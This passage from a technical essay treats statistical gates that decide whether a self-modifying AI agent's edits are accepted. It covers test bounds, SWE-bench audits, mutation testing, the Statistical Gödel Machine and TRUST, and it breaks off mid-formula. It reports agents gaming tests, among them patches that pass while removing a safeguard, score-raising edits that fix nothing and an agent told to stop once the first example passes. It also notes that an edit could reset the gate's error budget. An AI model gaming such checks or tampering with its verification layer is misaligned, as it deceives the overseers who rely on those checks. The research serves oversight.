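Most gates accept a candidate if it passes a set of tests. When nobody can list the affected cases or prove that the property holds for them, the test results are the main evidence about untested cases. What people can infer from these results depends on how they chose the tests and how the system found the candidate.

### The zero-failure bound

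Suppose the document agent acts without permission in a fraction p of the situations it meets in use. Testers pick n of these situations independently at random and run the agent once on each. The probability that it behaves properly every time is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Testers who see 300 clean runs can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, unless something has happened that had less than a one-in-twenty chance. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which n clean runs would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

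(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests support a bound of 0.3 per cent, and lower bounds need many more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at this rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
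| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 10 |

One failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The bound stays above zero however many tests pass, so random testing can put an upper limit on how often an agent breaks a prohibition but can't show that it never does.

Two papers in 1993 examined the testing of software that must almost never fail. Engineers often want a flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli also rejected an apparent shortcut, having separate teams write several versions of the program. If three versions each fail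 once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion runs. But different teams can make the same mistake, and showing that the failures are independent enough would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no information about a system's failure rate, and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, should give it only about even odds of surviving the next thousand. Much higher confidence requires other strong evidence, such as experience with similar systems or a formal proof. They doubted that such evidence could justify enough confidence for the most demanding reliability targets.

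Both papers argue that testing can't show how safe such software is, not that the software is unsafe. Self-modification adds to the problem because every edit creates a new version, and the old version's test results are evidence about the new one only in cases the edit cannot affect. If a test costs ten cents, supporting a bound of one in a million on the failure rate would cost about $300,000 for each candidate version.

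### Why the bound fails for accepted edits

The derivation assumes that testers sample from the conditions of use. Most validation suites instead consist of cases that someone already had, such as past failures, examples that developers wrote or tasks from a public benchmark. Suppose that 5 per cent of users' documents are handwritten and the suite contains only typed ones. An agent that fails on every handwritten document can pass a million tests. The formula then gives a bound of 3 in a million, although the true failure rate is 5 per cent.

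Conditions of use also change, sometimes because of the edit itself. If an edit gives the document agent a tool for paying invoices, users will start asking it to make payments. Even a carefully drawn sample of last month's requests contains none of these.

Selecting candidates by their test results causes a different error, even if the tests are a perfect random sample. The 5 per cent is the chance that one particular candidate, fixed before the tests were drawn, passes by luck. A self-modifying system can try many candidates and keep any that pass. If 100 candidates each fail in 1 per cent of cases, and each gets a fresh set of 300 tests, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. The upper bound on each passing candidate's failure rate is just under 1 per cent, which is too low. The method can therefore be wrong about every candidate the system adopts,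 even though it is right about 95 per cent of those tested. Reusing the same tests adds to the problem.

A proposer that can see the tests, or detailed reports of which ones failed, can write an edit that handles exactly those cases. Such an edit is certain to pass however it behaves on other cases, so the number of tests it passed provides no information about its failure rate.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

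Automated program repair provides direct evidence of how often this happens, because it also generates edits and keeps those that pass. Researchers in this field call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" if it fixes the fault.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches that three repair systems had reported as successes. Most failed even the tests they had supposedly passed, because of errors in the software that ran the tests. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and many deleted functionality. Deleting a feature is an easy way to make a failing test pass if no other test uses that feature.

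Those systems searched for small changes to existing code. Language models write far better patches, and the most studied ones were written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent reads the issue and writes a patch, and the benchmark checks it with tests that the project's developers wrote. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for clear descriptions and suitable tests.

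Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the project's existing test files, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed.

They then used a language model to write tests on which a tool's patch and the developers' patch gave different results, and found such a test for 29.6 per cent of passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong.

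One of the wrong patches shows how an edit that passes the tests can remove a safeguard. A mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false reports but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

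Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests and rescored 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 per cent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 used the wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

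The new tests could also be wrong. A language model wrote them after seeing the developers' patch, so a test might reject a good patch that solves the issue differently. Yu and colleagues found tests like this in 53 tasks and corrected them. Even without those tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15 per cent of the original total. The rejected patches also vary in how much harm they would do. One new test gives a database program a password that is a number instead of text, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it.

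The 11 and 20 per cent figures both show that the problem remained common after people had screened the benchmark. The studies used different agents and different standards of correctness, so the higher figure doesn't mean the problem grew between them.

Some wrong patches break code far from the edit. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Resolving one issue required a change to how the function `escape()` formats text. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so it needs a matching change. A patch that changes only `escape()` passes every test because none runs `urlize()` on the new format. Tracing the dependencies from `escape()` would have shown that `urlize()` was affected.

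Errors in recording test results can also turn a failure into a pass. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. It used both additional tests and a corrected program for reading the test output, so only some of the 169 errors were due to missing tests.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to include them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing (the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of human patches that the projects had already adopted). This figure is larger than the previous one, but it isn't a count of incorrect patches, because many of the objections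 concerned style or project conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Some audits of the same benchmarks found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions, so their figures are not evidence that wrong patches pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and found such tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The rate among the other tasks may be much lower, because tasks that models often fail are more likely to have such tests.

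A test that rejects a correct patch can influence which edits are kept, though it does not endanger the property. If a test requires a particular error message that is not in the task description, a system that selects for high scores will favour edits that happen to produce that message.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. In many of these, the tests require details that the task doesn't specify, or the description is incomplete or misleading. Only one of its categories of fault, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and AI agents under human supervision chose it in 4.1 per cent.

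Weak tests may be more common than this, because both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' success rates fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed. It also gives an earlier estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent error rate, which doesn't separate tests that are too strict from tests that are too weak. The distinction matters to anyone who uses a benchmark to decide whether to accept a modification, because loosening an overly strict test doesn't add a missing one.

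### How the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench Verified to evaluate its own edits, so any weakness in those tests affects which agents it favours. It keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current version. In each of 80 iterations, an agent from the archive edits its own code, and the system tests the result on benchmark tasks. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

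This rule is useful for exploration because a poor agent may contain an idea that helps a later one. But it is a very weak way to preserve a property, because an agent that breaks a prohibition can stay in the archive and pass on its code unless the breach stops it from editing code.

Zhang and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. If 11 to 20 per cent of the best agent's passing patches on SWE-bench were wrong, its real success rate would be 40 to 45 per cent, still a large improvement. That error rate comes from other agents, however, and selecting for passes over many iterations could raise the share of wrong patches. The improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks, which suggests the agents had not merely adapted to one set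 of tests.

The same researchers reported an edit that raised the score without fixing the fault it was meant to fix. A rule based only on the score treats such an edit the same as a real repair.

### Planting faults to measure a suite

Testers can estimate what a suite would miss by running it on programs they know to be wrong. In mutation testing, they make copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and run the suite on each copy. The suite "kills" a mutant if any test fails, and the mutation score is the fraction of mutants it kills.

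A test suite's mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults it detects, indicates how likely the suite is to detect a harmful edit, as long as real harmful edits resemble the planted faults.

Some changes have no effect on behaviour, such as swapping the order of two independent steps. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so testers should leave them out of the score. Testers have to identify them by examining what the program should do. If they label every surviving mutant as equivalent, any suite gets a perfect score.

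A test suite detects a mutant only if some test runs the changed code with an input that makes the change matter, and the effect reaches something the test checks. Line coverage measures only whether the tests run the code. In a study by Yu and colleagues, the first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for previously unexecuted lines near the edit raised this only to 198. The number rose to 251 after the researchers generated subtly wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them.

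Mutation testing can also show whether a suite needs different inputs or stricter checks. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, the experiment in which a frozen suite caught 5 of 10 planted faults, compared each missed mutant with the original program step by step. The program rebuilds a chat window from messages that may arrive late, twice or out of order. One mutant ignored capitalization when comparing the names of chat sessions. No test used two names that differed only in capitalization, so the mutant behaved exactly like the original program and stricter checks would not have caught it. The suite needed a test with two such names.

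Another missed mutant stored only the most recent message for detecting duplicates, so its internal record was wrong. No test examined that record, though a check on it would have caught the fault. Instead of adding that check, the researchers added a test that sends a message, then a different one, then the first again. Before writing the new tests, they recorded which input should expose each of the five missed faults, and all five predictions were right.

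An earlier version of this suite had passed a common check on test quality by accepting the correct program and rejecting a version full of defects, which failed eight of the eleven tests. Yet when the researchers removed the main protection against duplicate messages, all eleven tests still passed. This was because a second mechanism, which discards messages with old sequence numbers, happened to block the same duplicates in the tests. Rejecting an obviously broken program shows very little about whether a suite will detect a single fault.

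### Deleting the checks one at a time

Mutation testing can test a checker as well as the program it checks. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) applied it to a program he had written to verify that published results match the files behind them. An outside engineer had gotten false numbers past the verifier by replacing one file with the word "null". The verifier then had nothing to compare the numbers with, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass.

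Hill deleted the verifier's 112 refusal statements one at a time, and in 75 cases all his tests still passed. He then fixed four more forgeries he had found by hand and added tests for them. After that, his tests detected 39 of 119 deletions, compared with 37 of 112 before. Both additional detections were of refusals introduced by the fixes, so testing the known forgeries had not improved detection for any of the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal raised the total to 112 of 119. That improvement was partly to be expected, because the new tests targeted the same statements he was deleting. The results also come from only one program.

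*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) reports a similar test of a system that governs software projects. Nidus keeps a project's requirements, its architecture and the links between them in one structured file. People and language models can propose changes, but Nidus stores a change only if the result satisfies a set of formal rules. Every stored version therefore satisfies the rules in force when it was stored, but a change can still do damage that the rules do not describe.

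To look for such damage, he tried to delete 49 elements from a trial file, one at a time. Nidus rejected 32 of the deletions:

| Element deleted | Attempts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements to the design | 11 | 11 |
| Components | 6 | 6 |
| Design elements | 6 | 6 |
| Requirements | 11 | 9 |
| Connections between components | 5 | 0 |
| The formal rules themselves | 10 | 0 |

The ten rules could be removed because the trial file lacked a setting that makes rules permanent in the real file. Excluding those ten attempts, Nidus caught 32 of 39. The five connections revealed a real gap, which Gorinevski closed with a new rule. He tested his own system, and only for deletions. An edit that kept a requirement in place but weakened its wording might be much harder to catch.

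### A perfect score that did not last

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests gates, the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Its catalogue has 69 tasks, including work on contracts, accounts and code, each with a separate gate. The researchers took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it in a known way and ran the gate again. They then repeated the test with new kinds of fault.

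Forty-seven defects were found in gates that had already passed review. In 34 cases a gate accepted bad work, and in 2 it rejected good work. In the other 11, a gate rejected bad work but reported that it could not run.

Many of the gates that accepted bad work could succeed without examining anything. One checked that a set of accounts balanced but accepted an empty ledger, so an agent could complete the task by deleting all the entries. Another, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of real ones, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that was not on the list.

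Misreported failures also distorted the measurements. At one stage, 84 of 233 test cases came back as "could not run", and the researchers' software left them out of the total. The remaining cases gave a perfect result because the excluded cases were the difficult ones.

After repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 damaged pieces of work. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about 1.8 per cent, and the slightly wider interval that Bhardwaj and colleagues use gives 2.2 per cent. They then left the gates unchanged and tried new kinds of damage. This time the gates accepted 14 of 60, or 23.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 14.4 to 35.4 per cent. (They had first counted 21, but on inspection the gate had been right in seven of those cases.)

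The earlier damage had emptied each file or replaced everything in it. The new damage kept the structure and removed the content, leaving, for example, a contract with all its clause headings but no clauses. The researchers had also used the earlier damage to find and repair the defects, so a perfect score on it was unsurprising. Testing another thousand empty files would have lowered the calculated bound without revealing any of the 14 failures.

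In use, these gates could accept bad work more or less often than 23.3 per cent of the time, because agents' real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch than the planted ones. The figure does show how misleading the bound of 2.2 per cent was. Three of the 14 failures had a flaw that the researchers had already fixed in another gate, which had accepted an operating manual with headings and no text. They had not applied the fix to three other gates with the same flaw, and none of the original 171 tests could have revealed the omission.

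## Statistical acceptance rules for a sequence of edits

A test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate accepts, on average, one useless edit in twenty. If a system proposes 100 useless edits and tests each one separately at this rate, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A slightly harmful edit is almost as likely to pass as a useless one.

Designers can set an error budget, which limits the probability of false acceptance over the whole sequence of edits. A false acceptance means adopting a candidate that does not meet the stated criterion, such as being better than the incumbent. Let δ be the budget and αₖ the error rate allowed in the kth test. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if the αₖ add up to at most δ, the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most δ.

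With a budget of 0.05 and exactly 100 tests, each test can have an error rate of 0.0005. If nobody knows how many edits there will be, the gate can use a series that shrinks fast enough:

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

The fractions 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … add up to 1, so the total never exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005.

### Bio-creep in medical software

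Medical regulators had to consider sequences of updates before the current self-modifying agents existed. A medical device manufacturer can retrain a prediction model as new patient data arrive, and software is much easier to update than a drug. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will keep the device safe and effective. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied automatic rules for approving such updates.

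One simple rule is to approve an update unless it is worse than the current model by more than a small margin. Statisticians call this a noninferiority test. The permitted losses can add up over many updates, a gradual decline known as bio-creep.

Bio-creep can happen even if the tests never make a mistake, because the acceptance rule allows each new version to be slightly worse than the one before. An error budget alone therefore can't prevent it. A comparison with an older version can, because it measures the total loss since that version. Test errors add to the decline by letting through some versions that are worse than the margin allows.

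In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under rules without error guarantees. Two rules that controlled errors limited it and still approved most of the beneficial updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat this work as a main forerunner in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They explain that Feng and colleagues compare updates with models already approved, and that one version of the error control bounds the probability of approving any bad update over an unlimited period. Feng and colleagues also found that such rules become less able to approve good updates as the error budget shrinks.

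The guarantee depends on the data coming from the same distribution throughout. A hospital's patients and equipment change, so an update that did well on last year's patients may do badly on this year's. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies approval rules meant to control errors even when the distribution shifts.

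### Judging a new policy from old records

The main forerunner for edits to a learned policy is *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Its method evaluates a new policy from records of what happened under earlier ones, without putting the new policy into use. The system adopts the new policy only if, with high confidence, its average reward is above a level the user has chosen. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

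The standard way to use old records is to reweight them. If the old policy asked the user for confirmation in 20 per cent of cases of a certain kind, and the new one would ask in 60 per cent, then each record in which the old policy asked counts three times. This works only if the old policy sometimes did whatever the new one would do. Records of an agent that never paid an invoice contain no evidence about how well a new policy would pay invoices. The environment must also stay the same from when the records were made to when the new policy is used.

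Thomas and colleagues present an algorithm for repeated updates. Wu and colleagues point out, however, that a separate guarantee for each update does not cover the whole sequence, and that covering the sequence requires dividing a total error level among the updates.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues replace Schmidhuber's proof of usefulness with statistical evidence that a candidate has a higher average score than the incumbent. Their procedure, in its current version, has five steps:

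1. The proposer suggests candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing test cases and the statistical test.
3. It opens attempt number k and reserves αₖ from the error budget before it sees any results. An attempt that fails or breaks off still uses up its share.
4. It draws fresh cases at random and runs both versions on each.
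5. It adopts the candidate if the evidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise keeps the incumbent.

The evidence is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on the candidate. Let X be the candidate's score on a case minus the incumbent's. If answers are simply right or wrong, X is 1 when only the candidate is right, −1 when only the incumbent is right and 0 when they tie. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on every case. After n cases the wealth is:

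Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged. The gate adopts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/αₖ.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. The probability of ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality. For example, if a gambler who stops on reaching 40 had more than a 1 in 40 chance of getting there, their expected wealth on stopping would be more than 1, which is impossible.

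With λ = 0.5, ten wins in a row are enough to reach the first attempt's threshold of 40 (α₁ = 0.025). By the hundredth attempt, the threshold is 202,000, which takes 31 wins in a row.

The gate can check the wealth after every case and stop as soon as the wealth reaches the threshold. A test designed for a fixed number of cases doesn't allow this, because repeated checking gives a useless candidate many chances to pass by luck. The gate must choose λ in advance. It can average the wealth from several values of λ, but it can't use only the value that turned out to do best.

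Freezing the candidate before testing makes clear that the result is evidence about that particular candidate. If a network trained at a lower learning rate passes, the test supports adopting that network, but it doesn't show that the lower rate is better for future training. To show that, the system would have to compare repeated training runs at the old and new rates.

### The theorem for the whole sequence

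Wu and colleagues' theorem has two premises:

- Given everything that happened before attempt k, the probability that the gate adopts a candidate no better than the incumbent is at most αₖ.
- The gate fixes αₖ before collecting the evidence, and the αₖ add up to at most δ, however the sequence unfolds.

The probability that the system ever makes a false acceptance is then at most δ.

To prove this, let Hₖ be the event that the kth candidate is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ the event that the gate adopts it. Both versions are frozen before the test begins, so the earlier history already determines whether Hₖ is true, although nobody knows the answer. Consider all the histories in which Hₖ is true. In each one, the first premise limits the probability of adoption to αₖ. Averaging over all histories gives:

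P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ E[αₖ]

The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of these probabilities. That sum is at most E[α₁ + α₂ + …], which is at most δ by the second premise.

The proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent. A proposer can use every earlier result to design the next candidate, as long as the evidence in the new attempt is valid for that candidate. The proof also holds no matter how many of the candidates are bad.

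Suppose the scoring rule and the distribution of cases stay the same, and the version that runs is the one that passed. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted edit raises the true average score. This is a probabilistic form of the induction over accepted edits. The guarantee also holds if the system accepts no edits and so never improves.

The gate's code, its access to test data and its record of the error budget must belong to the protected verification layer. Otherwise, an edit could reset the attempt counter to 1 and restore error budget that the system had already used.

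### How much evidence an improvement needs

A gate's power is the probability that it adopts a candidate that is in fact good. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for a chosen power, using a simpler test with a fixed number of cases. The test takes the average of X over n pairs of runs, subtracts √(2 ln(1/α)/n) as an allowance for luck, and accepts if the result is positive. If the candidate's true gain is μ and the acceptable chance of missing it is m, the following number of pairs is enough:

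n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/m))²

For a power of 90 per cent, m is 0.1. With αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], this gives:

| Attempt | Error rate allowed | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 9,460 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 14,700 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 20,100 | 503,000 |

The hundredth attempt has an error rate about 5,000 times smaller than the first but needs only about twice as many pairs, because n depends on the logarithm of α. The size of the gain matters far more, since detecting a gain of one percentage point takes 25 times as many pairs as detecting one of five points. At ten cents a run, the first attempt in the table would cost about $1,900 for a five-point gain and $47,000 for a one-point gain.

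These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because the formula covers the case where scores vary as much as possible. When ties are frequent, a test that makes use of them can need fewer pairs.

Even the best test may have little power when the number of pairs is small and fixed. Wu and colleagues calculated the power to detect a gain of 0.10 with at most 512 observations, each either +1 or −1. Their betting test had a power of 28.7 per cent at an error rate of 0.05, but only 4.6 per cent at the stricter rate allowed in the tenth attempt. No test could exceed 14.6 per cent at that rate in this model. A better statistic would help, but detecting most such gains would require more data or a larger error rate.

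### Simulations of the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first simulated a system that adjusts a program for calculating areas under curves. The program's only setting is the number of intervals it divides each curve into. Its score is the share of 36 problems it solves to within a given tolerance, so the researchers know the true effect of every edit. They ran 2,000 simulations with 40 proposed edits each. Every proposed edit first went through a quick screen on eight randomly drawn problems.

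With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

| Rule | Simulations with a false acceptance | Final score | Average pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes the screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone let through at least one harmful edit in over three quarters of the simulations, but it still produced most of the improvement with about a ninth of the testing. Fresh confirmation tests prevented these errors. The shared error budget made no visible difference, because confirming each candidate separately did just as well. When the tolerance was ten times stricter, even screening alone made no false acceptances, and all three rules that adopted edits reached the same final score.

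A second set of simulations mixed good, useless and harmful edits. Testing each edit separately led to a false acceptance in 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of runs, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent for the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all the difference came from useless edits rather than harmful ones. The Statistical Gödel Machine's stricter rule also rejected more good edits and ended with a lower score in all four settings. When the largest available gains were 0.10, it adopted about 0.3 good edits per run, compared with 1.3 under separate testing.

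Separate testing did much better here than one might expect from the 99.4 per cent calculation, because only about four useless edits per run passed the screen and the betting test accepted them much less often than its nominal 5 per cent. A less cautious test on a longer sequence would make more mistakes, and separate testing offers no guarantee against this.

Wu and colleagues also ran their procedure on a real image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies at different learning rates and tested the best one against the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. They replaced the betting statistic with an exact test for right and wrong answers. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. In the second, the candidate had been 0.43 percentage points ahead on development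 data, but on the fresh draws the same counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the incumbent.

This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts can't show how often it makes mistakes over a long sequence. The result also applies only to the average over that pool of images. Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier learning runs as certified improvements, because the recorded confidence bounds don't support the acceptances.

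### TRUST and the share of bad edits

A gate that limits the chance of accepting even one bad edit can end up rejecting most improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that instead limits the expected share of bad edits among those it accepts.

An edit counts as bad if it lowers the true average score by at least ε, a margin that the designers choose. Let R be the number of edits accepted by the end of the run and F the number of these that are bad. The false evolution rate is:

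FER = E[F/max(R, 1)]

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero if the gate accepts nothing. The aim is to keep FER at or below a budget q.

TRUST also uses a betting statistic and accepts a candidate when it reaches 1/αₜ. Before each test, the gate chooses a fraction ρₜ of the budget Bₜ that remains. If it has already accepted R edits, then:

αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum

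cost to the budget = αₜ/(R + 1)

Suppose q is 0.30 and the system spreads it evenly over 30 rounds, so each round's share is 0.01. Before the first acceptance, this share allows an error rate of 0.01, so the wealth must reach 100. After four acceptances, the same share allows an error rate of 0.05, so a wealth of 20 is enough.

The rule works because one bad edit makes up a smaller share of a longer list. If the gate has already accepted R edits and then accepts a bad one, that edit can add at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad edits. The probability of this mistake is at most αₜ, so its expected contribution is at most αₜ/(R + 1). The rule keeps the sum of these bounds at or below q, so FER is also at most q.

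A language model decides how much of the error budget to allocate to each test, based on the proposed edit and the history of earlier rounds. The guarantee holds however the model divides the budget, because the gate fixes the error rate before each test and can't use more than remains. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9 per cent with this guidance and 43.8 per cent without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

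### Results for TRUST

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. Each run had 30 rounds, and each combination of benchmark, model and gate had five runs. A gate could use up to 40 examples per round from a pool of 200, while 300 other examples measured the true effects. The averages over all six combinations were:

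| Gate | Final gain (percentage points) | Accepted edits that did not help | Good candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (any higher validation score) | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE (5% error rate for each candidate) | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

One programming run shows how the greedy gate can fail. In round 17, the proposer changed an instruction so that the agent would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the task. The average score rose from 60.5 to 64.5 per cent on the 40 validation problems, where four improved and two got worse, but fell from 75.1 to 67.0 per cent on the 300 held-out problems. One of the new programs, written to count the days off in a year, ignored any days left over after the full weeks. It still passed the first example, which had exactly two full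 weeks.

TRUST avoided most such losses and had the highest average gain, although it rejected about six out of every seven good candidates. The researchers had given the initial agent obvious weaknesses, so a few large repairs could produce most of the gain. A gate this strict might do less well on a mature agent that can improve only in small steps.

The drop from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent is in the share of accepted edits that failed to help on the held-out examples. The theorem does not guarantee this drop. With the settings used, q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, it guarantees only that the expected share of accepted edits that lose ten points or more is at most 30 per cent. PACE had an even lower measured share of unhelpful edits than TRUST, although it has no guarantee for the whole run.

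The margin also makes bio-creep possible. Five accepted edits that each lose nine points would lower the score by 45 points, though none would count as bad. This didn't happen with the main settings. In tests on one benchmark, TRUST accepted no edits with a margin of zero, and with a margin of 0.15 the share of unhelpful edits was 57.7 per cent.

The comparison disadvantages the Statistical Gödel Machine because 40 examples are too few for its test. Even with a generous total budget of 0.5, the Hoeffding formula requires a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. Gao and colleagues did not test the betting version that Wu and colleagues now use.

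### The assumption about reused examples

TRUST draws from the same 200 examples in every round, and the proposer receives feedback on earlier results. After five rounds of 40 examples, about two thirds of the pool has appeared. A candidate may do better on these examples than on new ones because the proposer has learned from them.

To allow for this, TRUST requires stronger evidence when it is likely to draw a used example. The proof assumes that, for a bad candidate, reuse never raises the expected result by more than a chosen β. The test rescales score differences from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, so the main setting of β = 0.01 allows for an advantage of two percentage points. If the real advantage is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give no way to determine the right β from data.

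TRUST's stress test shows that the advantage can be much larger. A greedy gate used the same 20 examples both to propose edits and to judge them. After ten rounds, the score rose by 24.4 points on these examples but fell by 2.2 points on new ones. In one case, the agent stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. It later retrieved this memory for a question about a Korean group because both questions contained the word "album", and the memory took the place of a paragraph the agent needed. TRUST's main experiments reuse examples less intensively, so the advantage there is probably smaller, but nobody has shown that it stays below two points.

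### Choosing between the two limits

These guarantees can allow very different numbers of bad edits. If a system accepts 100 edits per run, a 5 per cent limit on the expected share of bad edits allows about five in every run, whereas a 5 per cent limit on the chance of any bad edit means that at least 95 per cent of runs contain none.

For the same definition of a bad edit, a limit on the chance of accepting any bad edit also limits the expected share of accepted edits that are bad, but the reverse isn't true. The chance and the expected share are equal if every candidate is bad, because the share is then 100 per cent as soon as the gate accepts anything. TRUST's target has an advantage when there are many good edits, because each acceptance allows the gate to be less strict with the next candidate.

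Limiting the share of accepted edits that are bad seems reasonable for prompt edits that each do limited damage and are easy to undo. It is a poor choice when a single bad edit could do serious harm, because earlier successes relax the test for later edits. For example, edits that improved only the agent's date formatting would relax the test for an edit to its payment tool.

### SEA and edits that change the conditions of testing

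Both theorems treat the distribution of cases as fixed, but an edit can change which cases the agent meets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes SEA, a system from July 2026 that tries to correct for this. Its gate builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes a lower confidence bound on the gain and then subtracts a penalty:

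adjusted gain = lower bound − s × W

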